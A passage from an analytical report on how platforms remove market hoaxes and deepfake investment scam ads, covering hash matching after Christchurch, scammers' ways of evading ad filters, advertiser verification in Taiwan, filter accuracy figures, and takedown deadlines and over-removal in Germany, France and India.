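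Truong and colleagues did not simulate suspensions, and the 90% follows from a choice they made rather than a measurement. Still, the FCA found a similar pattern in its own checks, in which advertisers it had already named were responsible for more than half of the illegal ads. A suspension would probably achieve less on a real platform, because real offenders can open new accounts and the model's users can't.

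Platforms could also give moderators more time by slowing the spread of posts. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that Facebook recommend new posts more gradually and have people review those likely to go viral before they do. Truong and colleagues suggest showing a doubtful post to fewer people while reviewers decide whether it is illegal. Under the half-life formula, doubling the time a post takes to collect half its views has the same effect as halving its time online. Removing the forged profit warning after 90 minutes would then prevent 68% of its views instead of 46%.

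In the first half of 2025, Facebook reduced the distribution of items in the EU about 9 million times because fact-checkers had found them misleading. About 7 million of those reductions were automated. This approach can cover false claims that break no law or removal rule. But it depends on an existing fact-check, so it is better suited to copies of a known falsehood than to the first post of a new one, such as an invented takeover.

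Slowing the feed would also have less effect on professional traders, who can follow market-news accounts directly or receive headlines through services outside the platform. Trading desks saw the false tariff headline first, so a slower feed would mainly have protected small investors, many of whom would otherwise have bought near the top.

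## Copies and replacements: the Christchurch video and deepfake investment ads

In Truong and colleagues' simulation, users posted illegal messages at the same rate however fast the platform removed them. On a real platform, someone whose post is removed can upload another, and AI has made replacements easier to produce. If posting increases faster than removal speeds up, more falsehoods will be online at any moment, even though each disappears sooner.

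The best figures on removing copies come from a video that had nothing to do with AI or markets. On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook.

### 1.5 million copies in a day

According to Facebook's account in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), fewer than 200 people watched the Christchurch broadcast live, and none of them reported it. The first report came 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police, when it had about 4,000 views.

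This was about as quick as a response to an outside body can be, but somebody had already posted a link to a copy on the message board 8chan. Over the next 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies. It blocked more than 1.2 million of them during upload, so nobody saw them. The other 300,000 or so appeared on the site first, at an average of 12,500 an hour, and no outside partner could have written notices at that rate. Rosen gives no view count for those 300,000, so we cannot tell how much exposure the blocking prevented.

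Facebook could block so many copies because it had one known video to look for. According to *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019), the company made a digital fingerprint of the original and automatically removed uploads that looked similar. Some copies got past this check because people had filmed the video playing on a screen or deliberately edited it. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions and began matching the soundtrack as well, since a clip filmed off a screen still had the same sound.

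### How fingerprint matching works

A fingerprint, or hash, is a number that a program calculates from a file. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash describes the rough pattern of an image, so a resized or recompressed copy gets almost the same number. PDQ, a perceptual hash that Facebook released in 2019, reduces an image to 256 binary digits. Two images usually count as a match if their hashes differ in about 30 digits or fewer, whereas the hashes of unrelated images differ in about 128.

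Companies share these fingerprints through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a non-profit that technology firms founded in 2017. When one member finds a terrorist video, it adds the video's hash to a shared database, with labels but no user data. Other members check uploads against the database and apply their own rules to any match. Unlike in a takedown partnership, nobody asks the platform to remove anything, but the database lets it recognise an item before anyone reports it there.

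By the end of 2025, the database held about 2.4 million hashes for 408,000 distinct images, videos and documents, or about six per item, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). More than 90,000 of the hashes carried the Christchurch label, nearly seven years after the attack.

A similar database for market falsehoods would be harder to run. GIFCT accepts only terrorist and violent extremist material, which its members broadly agree on. Facebook could block every Christchurch clip regardless of context because it had banned the video even in news reports. If a platform blocked every copy of a forged profit warning, it would also block screenshots that journalists or the company posted to expose it. X, where several of the price hoaxes spread, left GIFCT in 2025. Matching also starts only after somebody has identified the first copy, which is usually too late for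 a price hoax.

### Variants with nothing to copy

People who re-uploaded the Christchurch video wanted others to see that particular footage. They could crop it, film it off a screen or change its colours, but if they altered it too much, it would no longer be the same footage. Every version therefore kept something that a program could match.

A scammer does not need to preserve an original ad, because another celebrity, script or web address works equally well, and AI tools can change all three at once. A new face defeats image matching, a newly synthesised voice defeats the audio matching that helped Facebook in 2019, and a new domain gets round a list of blocked sites. Two such ads may have only the scheme in common, which a person can recognise but perceptual hashing can't detect.

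Platforms also sometimes miss copies that are easy to detect. All About Cookies' *Meta Made $14.3 Million From Facebook Medicare Scam Ads* describes 86 near-identical ads from a 2026 study of scams aimed at older Americans, all built around the same video. Meta removed 48 and left 38 running. Fingerprint matching should have found most of those 38, so AI was probably not the obstacle to removing them.

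### One script in sixteen countries

Between 9 February and 5 March 2026, the security company Bitdefender tracked 310 fraudulent ad campaigns on Meta's platforms. Bitdefender's *Global Scam Machines* reports more than 26,000 sightings of the ads, or about 1,000 a day and 84 per campaign, in at least 25 countries and over 15 languages. The researchers could see the same ad more than once, so the number of sightings is not the number of separate ads.

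The most widespread script described a banker or politician who tore off a microphone and stormed out of a live television interview. It ran in 16 countries with local names and broadcasters, and the British version used the BBC and the governor of the Bank of England. A viewer who clicked reached a fake news article and then a form for their name, email address and phone number. Soon afterwards a "broker" called and pressed for a deposit. The minimum on one Romanian page was 1,200 lei, roughly €240.

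The operators worked hard to get past Meta's checks. Some ads displayed the address of a real news site or google.com but sent people who clicked somewhere else. In Italy, the displayed addresses belonged to real restaurants in Florence. Other ads replaced Latin letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same, so a filter searching for a bank's name would miss it. The operators also registered more than ten imitations of the Swiss news site Blick, so losing one would have done them little harm.

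Sightings don't show how long each ad ran, but investigations of similar ads do. Social Media Lab's *The Hidden Game* examined an ad that Meta's library listed as active since 14 March 2025. It had been live for 22 hours in total, in short bursts, and switched between pictures of running shoes and Canadian politicians. Paul O'Brien, who runs financial crime intelligence at the Bank of Ireland, described the same method to McNamara, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) in *Investment scammers slip through cracks in EU Big Tech law*. Advertisers run one version for a few hours, switch it off and start another, and a single ad may have more than 50 versions. Debunk.org found similar lifetimes of 6 to 15 hours in the refund scams it studied.

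Accounts can also return with new ads after a takedown. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified 63 scam advertisers on Meta, mostly offering fake government benefits, that had spent a combined $49 million. Meta had removed ads from all 63 within the previous year, yet 30 were still advertising at the end of September 2025. The FCA had the same trouble with accounts that returned after its requests.

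Some traces of a scam campaign are harder to replace than a face or a domain. Bitdefender linked campaigns through tracking codes, shared advertising accounts and Russian marketing slang in the ads' internal labels, and concluded that two or three groups had probably used the same set of tools. Meta has all this information and also knows who paid for the ads. *The Scam Ad Machine* (Corrons, Karabeyli et al., 2026), a study for the security company Gen, found that ten advertisers were behind more than 56% of the scam ads in its sample. This concentration is another reason to suspend accounts rather than delete ads one by one.

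### Has AI raised the output?

A well-known deepfake of Barack Obama took about 56 hours to process in 2018, but a consumer graphics card can now produce something comparable in minutes, according to Rijo's *Explaining deepfake* (2026). *Social Media Platforms Host and Profit from Scams*, by Lavigne, Abrahams and colleagues, found that scammers used over 40 Facebook pages to run AI-generated investment ads posing as news during Canada's 2025 election campaign.

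Advertising platforms supply some of the tools themselves. Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz bought ads for an obviously dubious crypto scheme through resellers of Meta's advertising accounts. According to the reports collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, Meta's AI feature offered ten alternative versions, including AI-generated people and a new line about living paycheck to paycheck. It suggested running them all and spending the money on whichever performed best.

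It is much harder to show that scammers now run more ads than they would have without AI. Bitdefender's 310 campaigns come to about 12 new ones a day, which a small team could have managed with a template and a translation service. In *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source*, Taiwan's digital ministry (MODA) blames AI for mass-produced fraud but gives no count of AI-made items. Security companies have an interest in making the threat sound large, although their figures don't always support a steady rise. Digital Watch's *Nomani investment scam spreads across social media* covers a scheme that uses AI-generated videos. The security company ESET recorded overall growth in 2025, but its detections fell by 37% in the second half, while the videos were becoming more realistic. The fall may mean that there were fewer scams or that ESET's software was worse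 at finding them.

A proper test would compare the same operators' output before and after they adopted AI, or similar groups with and without it. These sources don't include such a comparison. AI has probably raised output somewhat, since it removes much of the work of making a new version, but nobody has shown by how much.

### What higher output does to the time available

The number of items online at any moment depends on how fast they arrive and how long they stay:

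items live = new items per hour × average hours online

This is Little's law, which John Little proved in 1961. It holds for any mix of short-lived and long-lived items, as long as arrivals and removals are steady over the period. If scammers post 1,000 new items an hour and each stays up for three hours on average, 3,000 are live at any moment. If they post 10,000 an hour and the average time online stays the same, 30,000 are live. To bring that back to 3,000, the platform must cut the average time online to 18 minutes.

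A notice system can't realistically handle 10,000 items an hour. At Meta's limit of 20 links per report, that would take 500 reports an hour. If each report takes half an hour, 250 people would have to be writing them around the clock. Reporting whole accounts, as Debunk.org does, would reduce the work only if each account runs many ads before its owner abandons it.

These rates are plausible. Corrons and colleagues analysed 14.5 million ads that ran on Meta in the EU and UK over 23 days, and nearly 31% linked to scams, phishing or malware. That is about 4.5 million ads, or some 8,100 an hour if all first appeared in that period. If each ran for ten hours, about 81,000 would have been live at any moment.

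But the number of live ads is a poor measure of harm. The 4.5 million scam ads received just over 300 million of the 10.7 billion impressions in the sample, or about 3%. The average scam ad had roughly 67 impressions, compared with about 1,000 for other ads. If a scammer has €1,000 to spend, making 50 versions instead of five spreads the same money more thinly. The scam also needs people to phone the victims, and a call centre already at capacity gains nothing from more ads. AI voice agents might remove that limit.

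AI-made variants therefore matter mainly because they help scammers avoid removal. If Meta takes down one version, scammers move their budget to another that its filters haven't seen. Removing an ad faster has little effect if the next one is ready, so platforms would do better to stop more scam ads before they run.

### Checking advertisers before they publish

If a platform blocks a share *s* of new items during upload, only the rest count towards the number live:

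items live = new items per hour × (1 − *s*) × average hours online

Blocking 90% of a tenfold increase would bring the flow back to 1,000 new ads an hour, and removing each ad after three hours would again keep the number online at 3,000. Advertiser verification is one way to block ads in advance, because it requires advertisers to prove who they are before buying any. Replacement then takes a new identity as well as a new email address.

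Taiwan has the most informative results. In 2023 it ordered platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. Unhappy with Meta's progress, regulators extended the rule to all advertisers in 2024 and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta complied after its staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, according to internal documents described by a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2025).

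The ministry's weekly scans of advertising platforms found 77,484 suspected investment scam ads at their 2024 peak. By June 2026 the average was about 388 a week, a fall of more than 99%, according to MODA's *United Against Fraud* (2026). Ads impersonating other people fell from 38,139 a week to about 670. In Meta's tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore by up to 29%, a much smaller effect.

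Both figures can be right. Meta's tests measured the immediate effect of verification, while the ministry compared the worst week with a much later average. In between, Taiwan also introduced its own AI scanning, a public reporting site, fines and a 24-hour deadline for removals. Taipei's city government reported one batch of 1,763 ads in the summer of 2025. Meta missed the deadline for only 77 of them, and Taipei Times (2025) reports that it was fined for those. Nobody can separate the effect of verification from that of the other measures, but it seems very unlikely that verification accounts for the whole 99%.

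The ministry's scans also miss some fraud. Reports to the public site have led the authorities to ask platforms to remove more than 20,000 items a month on average since September 2024, while the June scans found only about 4,600 ads a month. The totals aren't directly comparable because the public reports also cover ordinary posts and other kinds of fraud.

A search of Meta's ad library can also turn up few scam ads while others remain on its platforms. In Japan, Meta's staff worked out which search terms regulators used in the public library, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam ads they found. Meta says this is not misleading because it removes the ads from its platforms too. That is true of the ads its staff found, but those were the ones regulators were most likely to see. Carrier Management's report does not describe Meta doing this in Taiwan.

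Much of the fraud that Taiwan kept out went elsewhere. When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser there, its system showed the same ads more often in the advertiser's other target countries. According to one internal document, the harm moved along with the revenue. Scams also seem to move between platforms. O'Brien said some investment scams moved from Google's search engine to Meta after Google began verifying financial advertisers in Ireland in October 2024. A country that is alone in verifying advertisers protects its own residents but may prevent much less harm overall.

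Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of its revenue, and that it could start in any country within six weeks. Adheart's *Meta intensifies the fight against scam ads* reports that Meta aims to get 90% of its ad revenue from verified advertisers by the end of 2026. That could leave most of the problem in place, because scams and banned goods brought in about 10% of Meta's 2024 revenue by its own disputed estimate, and the unverified tenth could in principle include all of it.

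Verification is also less effective if scammers can buy or rent verified accounts. Scammers already hijack pages, and they rent advertising accounts from resellers, as Horwitz did. Still, Meta's system would not let Horwitz's crypto ads run in Taiwan or Singapore.

### What the filters catch

Automated detection is the other way to stop items in advance. Under the EU's common reporting format, platforms publish three measures of how well their filters work. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items the filter catches. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rules, and accuracy is the share of all its decisions that are correct.

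Trujillo and colleagues collected these figures for the second half of 2025. YouTube reported a recall of 0.9996 for ads and 0.0015 for users' posts. If those numbers are accurate, its filters catch all but four of every 10,000 bad ads, but only 15 of every 10,000 bad posts. The figure for posts is hard to reconcile with the 30 million actions that YouTube said it had taken on its own initiative. That figure may be a reporting error or rest on an unusual definition.

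Accuracy doesn't show how well the filters work, because nearly all posts are harmless and a filter that does nothing is right about those. YouTube's accuracy for posts was 98.9%, although it caught almost none of the harmful ones.

Together, though, the three measures reveal what kind of items a platform tested. If *p* is the share of items that break the rules, *r* the recall and *q* the precision, then the errors consist of missed items and false alarms:

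1 − accuracy = *p*(1 − *r*) + *pr*(1/*q* − 1)

For YouTube's posts this gives *p* of about 1%, which is plausible. For its ads, with an accuracy of 0.977 and a precision of 0.9627, it gives about 59%. Either most ads submitted to YouTube break its rules or, more probably, YouTube measured its filters on ads it already had some reason to suspect. In that case the 0.9996 is weak evidence of how the filters would handle a new deepfake ad that raised no suspicion. Facebook's figures imply that at most about one item in 10,000 broke the rules, so the two companies evidently tested very different things. The calculation is rough because YouTube reported ranges where the reporting rules called for single values.

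If the recall figures did apply to investment scams, they would greatly change the time available. The table assumes 10,000 new items an hour and a limit of 3,000 live items.

| Recall reported by | Recall | Items that get through per hour | Average time online that keeps 3,000 live |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, users' posts | 0.15% | 9,985 | 18 minutes |
| Facebook | 52% | 4,800 | 38 minutes |
| Instagram | 73% | 2,700 | 67 minutes |
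| TikTok | 93.8% | 620 | 4.8 hours |
| YouTube, ads | 99.96% | 4 | 31 days |

These figures cover every kind of rule-breaking, including nudity and spam, which are familiar targets for filters. Scammers also change their ads until one gets through. Suppose a filter catches 93.8% of scam ads, as TikTok reports for rule-breaking content in general, and a scammer submits 50 different versions. If the filter judged each one independently, the chance that at least one got through would be 96%. With five versions it would be 27%. Real versions share an advertiser and often a website, so a platform can lower those odds by suspending the account after it rejects the first few. According to the Reuters documents, Meta blocked a small advertiser for financial fraud only after at least eight flags.

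Looking for signs of AI is a weak way to find fraudulent ads. Rijo cites a 2025 study of three commercial deepfake detectors, none of which reliably separated fake footage from real. Many honest advertisers now use AI images too, so even a perfect detector could not by itself separate fraudulent ads from ordinary ones.

Meta has had more success checking for famous faces. It compares faces in ads with those of more than 500,000 public figures, and in tests this more than doubled the number of fraudulent ads it detected. The check still works when a scammer changes the script or domain, because the ad still needs the celebrity's face. It would probably not protect the finance director of a small listed company, whose face is unlikely to be on the list, and it can't help if the ad uses an invented expert.

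### Sharing what doesn't change

Even if variants differ in everything a viewer sees, platforms and banks can share details that change less often, such as web addresses, phone numbers and payment accounts. In October 2024 Google, the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and the DNS Research Federation announced the Global Signal Exchange for this purpose. A company that finds a fraudulent web address adds it to the exchange, and others can then block it on their own services. This is close to GIFCT's model, except that companies share addresses instead of fingerprints.

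A web address is easier to share than a judgement about whether a video is false, and one address may serve hundreds of ads. But a scammer can register a new address within minutes, so the exchange has to pass signals on faster than scammers change addresses. The number of signals shared is therefore not very informative. A more useful measure would be how many potential victims had not yet visited each site when other companies blocked it.

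Existing alert-sharing schemes are slower than that. In the UK, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) sends scam ad alerts to participating platforms and expects them to confirm removal within 48 hours. ASA's *A year in scams* reports that platforms met that deadline 96% of the time in 2025, against a target of 80%. If an ad runs 15 hours, a reply on the second day is too late unless the platform uses the alert to find the advertiser's other ads. LINE, a messaging service popular in Taiwan, worked with telephone companies and the island's domain registry to take down more than 1,500 phishing domains within 24 hours.

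Payment is the one step every version of an investment scam needs. In November 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase described a fake Tesla livestream in which a deepfake of Elon Musk promised to double any cryptocurrency viewers sent. Hundreds of its customers tried to pay. Arntz (2026), in *Deepfake Elon Musk nearly costs viewers $4.7 million in crypto*, reports that Coinbase stopped about $4.7 million, or 91% of the money, which implies that it failed to stop about $465,000. These are the company's own figures and leave out viewers who paid from other services.

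Coinbase's check worked without YouTube removing the video, and it would work as well on the fiftieth version of the livestream as on the first. It also protected people who already believed the deepfake, whom a takedown could no longer help.

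## Legal deadlines and over-removal

Payment checks and advertiser verification don't require anyone to judge whether a particular post is false, but meeting a legal deadline does, and quickly. The DSA sets no number of hours for acting on trusted flaggers' notices, but Germany, France and India each wrote a time limit into law. A fixed deadline gives a takedown partner something firmer than goodwill to rely on. It also makes some of a platform's mistakes more expensive than others, which can lead to over-removal, the removal of lawful content that should have stayed up.

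### Germany's 24 hours and seven days

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) applied in full from January 2018 to social networks with more than two million registered users in the country. After receiving a complaint, a network had 24 hours to remove a "manifestly unlawful" post and generally seven days to remove other unlawful posts. Fines could reach €50 million.

A network could exceed the seven days if its decision depended on whether a factual claim was false. Decisions about forged profit warnings nearly always do, so the law gave platforms the most time for the posts that move prices. That was probably sensible, since checking a company's accounts takes longer than recognising a banned symbol. The Act also covered only about twenty criminal offences, including incitement, threats, defamation and the forging of data meant as evidence, but not fraud or market manipulation. A false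 takeover story was covered only if it also amounted to a listed offence, such as defaming the company.

Under Germany's Network Enforcement Act, the Federal Office of Justice could fine a network for running a poor complaints system, but not for a single wrong decision. Its two best-known cases both concerned complaints systems. It fined Facebook €2 million in 2019 for under-counting complaints in its published report, and Telegram about €5 million in 2022, largely because users had no proper way to complain. Most of the Act lapsed in May 2024, when a German statute implementing the DSA replaced it.

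### Why France's Constitutional Council rejected the Avia law

The French parliament passed a harsher version in May 2020, named after its sponsor, Laetitia Avia. Large platforms would have had 24 hours to remove manifestly illegal hate speech and sexual content after any user reported it. Any website or host would have had one hour to remove terrorist or child abuse material after the authorities asked. Missing either deadline even once would have been a crime, with a fine of up to €250,000 for an individual and €1.25 million for a company.

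A group of senators sent the law to the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation before it takes effect. On 18 June 2020 the Council struck down both deadlines. It objected to the one-hour rule because officials alone decided what was illegal. An appeal did not suspend the deadline, and a host could not get a ruling from a judge within the hour, so it had to obey or risk prosecution.

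The Council rejected the 24-hour rule for different reasons. The rule required platforms, rather than a judge, to decide whether a post was illegal, even when the offence was technical or depended on context. Platforms had to examine every report within 24 hours, however many arrived, and the law gave no clear defence to a platform overwhelmed by them. The law also punished the first failure, not just repeated ones. The Council concluded that these rules were bound to encourage platforms to remove whatever users reported, whether or not it was manifestly illegal.

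The Council did not object to short deadlines in themselves. In August 2022 it upheld a French law that enforces an EU regulation on terrorist content, which also gives hosts one hour to remove material. That scheme lets the host and the author challenge an order in an administrative court, which has 72 hours to rule. A French deadline for market falsehoods would probably need similar court review, and it would be harder to defend, because "false information likely to move a share price" is much less precise than terrorist propaganda.

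### Why removal is the cheaper mistake

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how the incentive works. A platform receives 1,000 notices in a day, of which 60 concern clearly illegal posts and 700 concern clearly lawful ones. The other 240 are unclear, and 40 of those concern illegal posts. Leaving an illegal post up costs the platform €100 on average, because it runs a one-in-1,000 risk of a €100,000 fine. Removing a lawful post costs it 50 cents in lost advertising and occasional complaints. A careful legal check costs €10 and is always correct.

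| What the platform does with the 240 unclear posts | Cost to the platform | Lawful posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them all up | 40 × €100 = €4,000 | 0 |
| Checks each one | 240 × €10 = €2,400 | 0 |
| Removes them all | 200 × €0.50 = €100 | 200 |

Removing everything is 24 times cheaper than checking. With the 60 clear cases, the platform removes 300 posts, and two-thirds of them are lawful. More generally, if leaving up an illegal post costs *F* and removing a lawful one costs *c*, removal is the cheaper choice whenever the chance that the post is illegal exceeds:

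*c* / (*F* + *c*)

Here that is about 0.5%. A short deadline makes matters worse by leaving no time to check. A platform can get a lawyer's opinion in seven days, but probably not in three hours on a Sunday night.

In this example, checking is the cheapest option only if each wrongful removal costs the platform more than €12. Appeals and the DSA's requirements to give users reasons both raise that cost. A law can also reduce *F* by fining only systematic failures, as Germany's did.

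Platforms have the opposite incentive with paid ads, because banning an advertiser loses them revenue. This may be why Meta set its 95% threshold for banning suspected scammers. The same company can therefore have reason to delete a post that is probably lawful and keep an ad that is probably fraudulent. Fines for slow removal should do the most good and the least damage when they apply to ads.

### India's three hours

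India's amended IT rules, published in The Gazette of India (2026) on 10 February and in force from 20 February, cut the time to comply with a court order or government notice from 36 hours to three. As in the example, a platform risks more by leaving content up than by removing it. It keeps its legal immunity for users' posts when it removes content to comply with the rules, including content that its automated tools find, but it can lose that immunity if it leaves up something it should have removed.

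In India, a platform's deadline for removing content depends on who complains and about what. *IT Act & Rules*, guidance from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, lists three hours for a court or an authorised official, two hours for complaints about intimate images and impersonation, and 36 hours, previously 72, for most other requests. A chief executive who finds their face in a deepfake could therefore invoke a shorter deadline than a securities regulator. A company reporting a forged press release that shows nobody's face has to wait up to 36 hours unless it can persuade an official or a judge to act.

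The rules also address AI directly by covering realistic artificial audio, images and video. Platforms that help people make or share such material must use technical measures against fakes likely to deceive viewers about a person or event. The Pentagon picture would fall under that rule. The fake Lilly tweet and the tariff headline would not, because they were only text, though officials could still demand the removal of either if it broke an Indian law.

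Officials send their notices through Sahyog, an online portal that the Home Ministry's cybercrime centre set up (Hindustan Times, *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained*, 2026). Sahyog resembles a takedown partnership with the state as a partner that can threaten the platform's immunity. Ranjan's *Cybercrime crackdown* (2026) reports that agencies referred nearly 300,000 web addresses to platforms between March and July 2026, or about 1,950 a day. Sinha's *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court* (2026) adds that state authorities sent 82% of them. Since 2023 the police have also been able to send notices, and the notices can cover content that is illegal under any law, whereas older blocking powers were limited to grounds such as national security.

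The amendment also requires large platforms to use automated tools to find and remove content "exactly identical" to material they have already removed after a notice. *What is Modi’s automated takedown law* (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026) reports that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026, about 130 times as many as in the previous six months. Meta attributes the rise to its automated search for identical copies, not to more requests. The scale supports this explanation, because even if agencies had sent all of the 300,000 addresses to Meta, it would have restricted about 18 items for each, although the two counts cover periods that overlap only partly.

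It is less clear that all the copies were unlawful. The youth wing of the opposition Congress party sued Meta and the government on 25 November. Its petition lists posts that Meta made unavailable in India, including a birthday greeting and a wedding invitation, and says all they have in common is the name or photograph of the party's leader, Rahul Gandhi. One possible explanation is that an unlawful post contained a photograph that also appeared in harmless ones. The images would then be identical but the meanings different, as when a journalist publishes a screenshot of a forged profit warning.

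The petition is one side's case in a lawsuit, and a few disputed posts don't show the error rate among 5.44 million. A high total doesn't prove over-removal either. Indonesia had 20.6 million restrictions in the same period, and Meta says more than 20 million of them concerned alleged illegal gambling. But others besides Congress have complained. Sinha, a critic of the system, lists a political cartoonist whose Instagram account Meta restricted from September to October and the legal news site LiveLaw, which lost videos about Supreme Court proceedings.

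Users also struggle to contest a removal because they don't know who asked for it. Every notice in the Congress petition attributed the removal to an automated system "implemented pursuant to legal requirements", and none identified an order. *Blocked, never told why*, by Surya and Usmani, describes the same problem for a film critic who posted satire on X. Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reports that in December the ministry advised platforms to share government notices, including the alleged violation, with the users affected. The advice does not cover orders under the older blocking power.

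The three-hour limit remains in force while several court challenges are pending. X argues that officials may block content only under the older power, which requires written reasons and gives the speaker a chance to be heard. The Karnataka High Court rejected that argument in September 2025, and X appealed. Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal* reports that the Supreme Court paused the appeal and three related cases on 22 July 2026, while it considered a government request to take them over. *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra* (Benwal, 2026) reports that the Bombay High Court adjourned two of those cases indefinitely in September. LiveLaw and Congress have brought newer cases in Delhi against the automated searches. The Congress case returns to court on 18 January.

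### The stock exchange's ten hours

The National Stock Exchange of India had already obtained a shorter deadline for AI-made fakes before the new rules. In April 2024 it found Facebook ads in which a deepfake of its chief executive, Ashishkumar Chauhan, invited investors into a WhatsApp group for share tips. A second video promised that the exchange would reimburse losses. Because the exchange also supervises brokers and listed companies, an endorsement from its chief executive carried unusual weight.

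Bombay High Court's *National Stock Exchange of India Ltd. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024) reproduces a log of eleven fake pages that the exchange's contractor reported to Meta. Two came down only after the exchange sued. The other nine took an average of 12 days; one came down on the day of the report, and six took 16 days each. Unlike most platform figures, the log shows individual cases of AI-assisted investment fraud, but the exchange chose which pages to list.

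On 16 July 2024 the court ordered Meta, Telegram and other platforms to remove such material within 10 hours of a complaint from the exchange, or 14 at the latest. The exchange had asked for 10 hours, arguing that investors act on market information at once. It would send its complaints from a designated email address. The order thus closely resembled a takedown partnership, with a named partner, a dedicated channel and a deadline.

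For an ad that runs evenly for 60 days, removal after 12 days prevents 80% of the views and removal after ten hours prevents more than 99%. If the ads ran for only 6 to 15 hours, like the refund scams that Debunk.org studied, removal after ten hours would be too late to prevent most of the damage. But the order also covers pages and chat groups, and removing those can stop ads that haven't yet started. The order contains no response times from after July 2024, so it doesn't show whether platforms met the deadline.

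Only Telegram's lawyer appeared at the hearing. He accepted the IT rules but said Telegram could not take on an "adjudicatory or censorial function" by deciding what infringed the exchange's rights. That objection is reasonable for a channel that discusses shares and happens to have "NSE" in its name, but much weaker for a video in which Chauhan says things he never said, because the exchange can ask him whether he said them.

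The court later faced the harder kind of case when the exchange sought protection against accounts that used its trademark. It gave X, YouTube and domain registrars 36 hours, according to Bar & Bench's *Bombay High Court restrains use of ‘NSE’ mark*, compared with ten in the 2024 order. SCC Online's *Bombay High Court grants interim relief to NSE* reports that platforms may ask YouTubers to adjust their accounts. Platforms have time to do this within 36 hours but might not within ten.

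### What the studies of over-removal measured

A simple way to test for over-removal is to send companies flawed takedown notices and count how many comply. In 2004 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom put an out-of-copyright text by a nineteenth-century author on the servers of ten internet providers. It then complained in the name of an invented copyright owner, and seven of the ten removed the text. Rishabh Dara ran a similar test in India in 2011 for the Centre for Internet and Society, a research organisation. He sent flawed notices to seven companies under rules that gave them 36 hours to act, and six removed more than they should have.

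These tests are small and old, and neither included a comparison group with no deadline, but they show that some companies will remove lawful content without checking the complaint. In 2015, India's Supreme Court ruled that only a court order or government notice obliges a platform to remove content, so a false complaint from a member of the public has had much less force there since then.

Copyright takedowns have been studied at a much larger scale. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, nearly all of them sent to Google's search engine. In 4.2% of the requests, the material plainly wasn't the work the sender claimed to own, which would be about 4.5 million requests across the whole set. More than a quarter of the requests were questionable for some other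 reason. Most senders used software to search for copies, as some flaggers now do for scam ads.

The 4.2% is an error rate for notices, not removals, since Google rejects some requests. American law also sets no deadline in hours for copyright removals, but it makes immunity depend on prompt removal, so the incentive resembles India's. If Sahyog's notices had a similar error rate, about 12,500 of those sent in five months would be wrong, before any automated search for copies.

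The most quoted figure on over-removal is the share of deleted comments that were lawful, which is not the same as over-removal. It comes from a 2024 study by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank based at Vanderbilt University. In 2023 the think tank collected comments from popular Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden, checked which ones later vanished, and had legal experts assess those. Between 87.5% (YouTube in France) and 99.7% (Facebook in Germany) of the deleted comments were lawful.

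The law did not necessarily cause these deletions. Facebook and YouTube remove spam, insults and nudity under their own rules, though most of this content is legal. The owners of pages and channels also delete comments they dislike, and people delete their own. The study could not tell these kinds of deletion apart. Almost all comments are lawful, so deleting comments at random would also give a figure close to 100%. Sweden is the best check, because it had no law like Germany's, and 94.6% of the deleted comments there were lawful. If deadlines were the main cause, Sweden's figure should have been far below Germany's, but it was only five percentage points lower.

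Studies of the German law itself found little sign of over-removal. William Echikson and Olivia Knodt (2018), of the Brussels think tank CEPS, examined the platforms' reports for the law's first six months. Facebook removed 21.2% of the items in complaints under the law, YouTube 27.1% and Twitter 10.8%. A 2020 review for the German government by the law professor Martin Eifert also found no clear evidence of systematic over-removal.

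These removal rates show that platforms were not deleting everything users reported, but they are weaker evidence that the deletions were correct. The hypothetical platform in the earlier example also left 70% of reported posts up, and two-thirds of its removals were wrong. To measure over-removal, an independent reviewer has to judge a sample of the removed posts.

Facebook's figures are also very small, partly because its complaint form was hard to find. It received 886 complaints under the law in those six months, covering 1,704 items. Users mostly complained through the ordinary reporting button, and Facebook handled those reports under its own rules, so any over-removal there would not appear in the statistics. Some mistakes did become public, such as when Twitter blocked the satirical magazine *Titanic* in early January 2018 after it parodied a far-right politician's tweets.

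The German law probably caused less over-removal than its critics feared. It allowed extra time for disputed facts and did not punish single mistakes. India's rules have neither protection, and they apply each wrong notice to every identical copy. They therefore seem much more likely to remove lawful content, but nobody has yet measured how much.

### Whether any deadline could stop a price hoax

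The table applies the half-life formula to the legal deadlines. It assumes that someone sends a notice as soon as the content is published, that the platform takes the full time allowed, and that views halve every 80 minutes. The first assumption is very generous, since someone usually has to detect and check the content before sending a notice.

| Rule | Time allowed after a notice | Share of views prevented |
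|---|---|---|
| EU regulation on terrorist content | 1 hour | 59% |
| India, complaint about impersonation | 2 hours | 35% |
| India, court order or government notice | 3 hours | 21% |
| Stock exchange order | 10 hours | under 1% |
| Germany, manifestly unlawful posts | 24 hours | about 0% |

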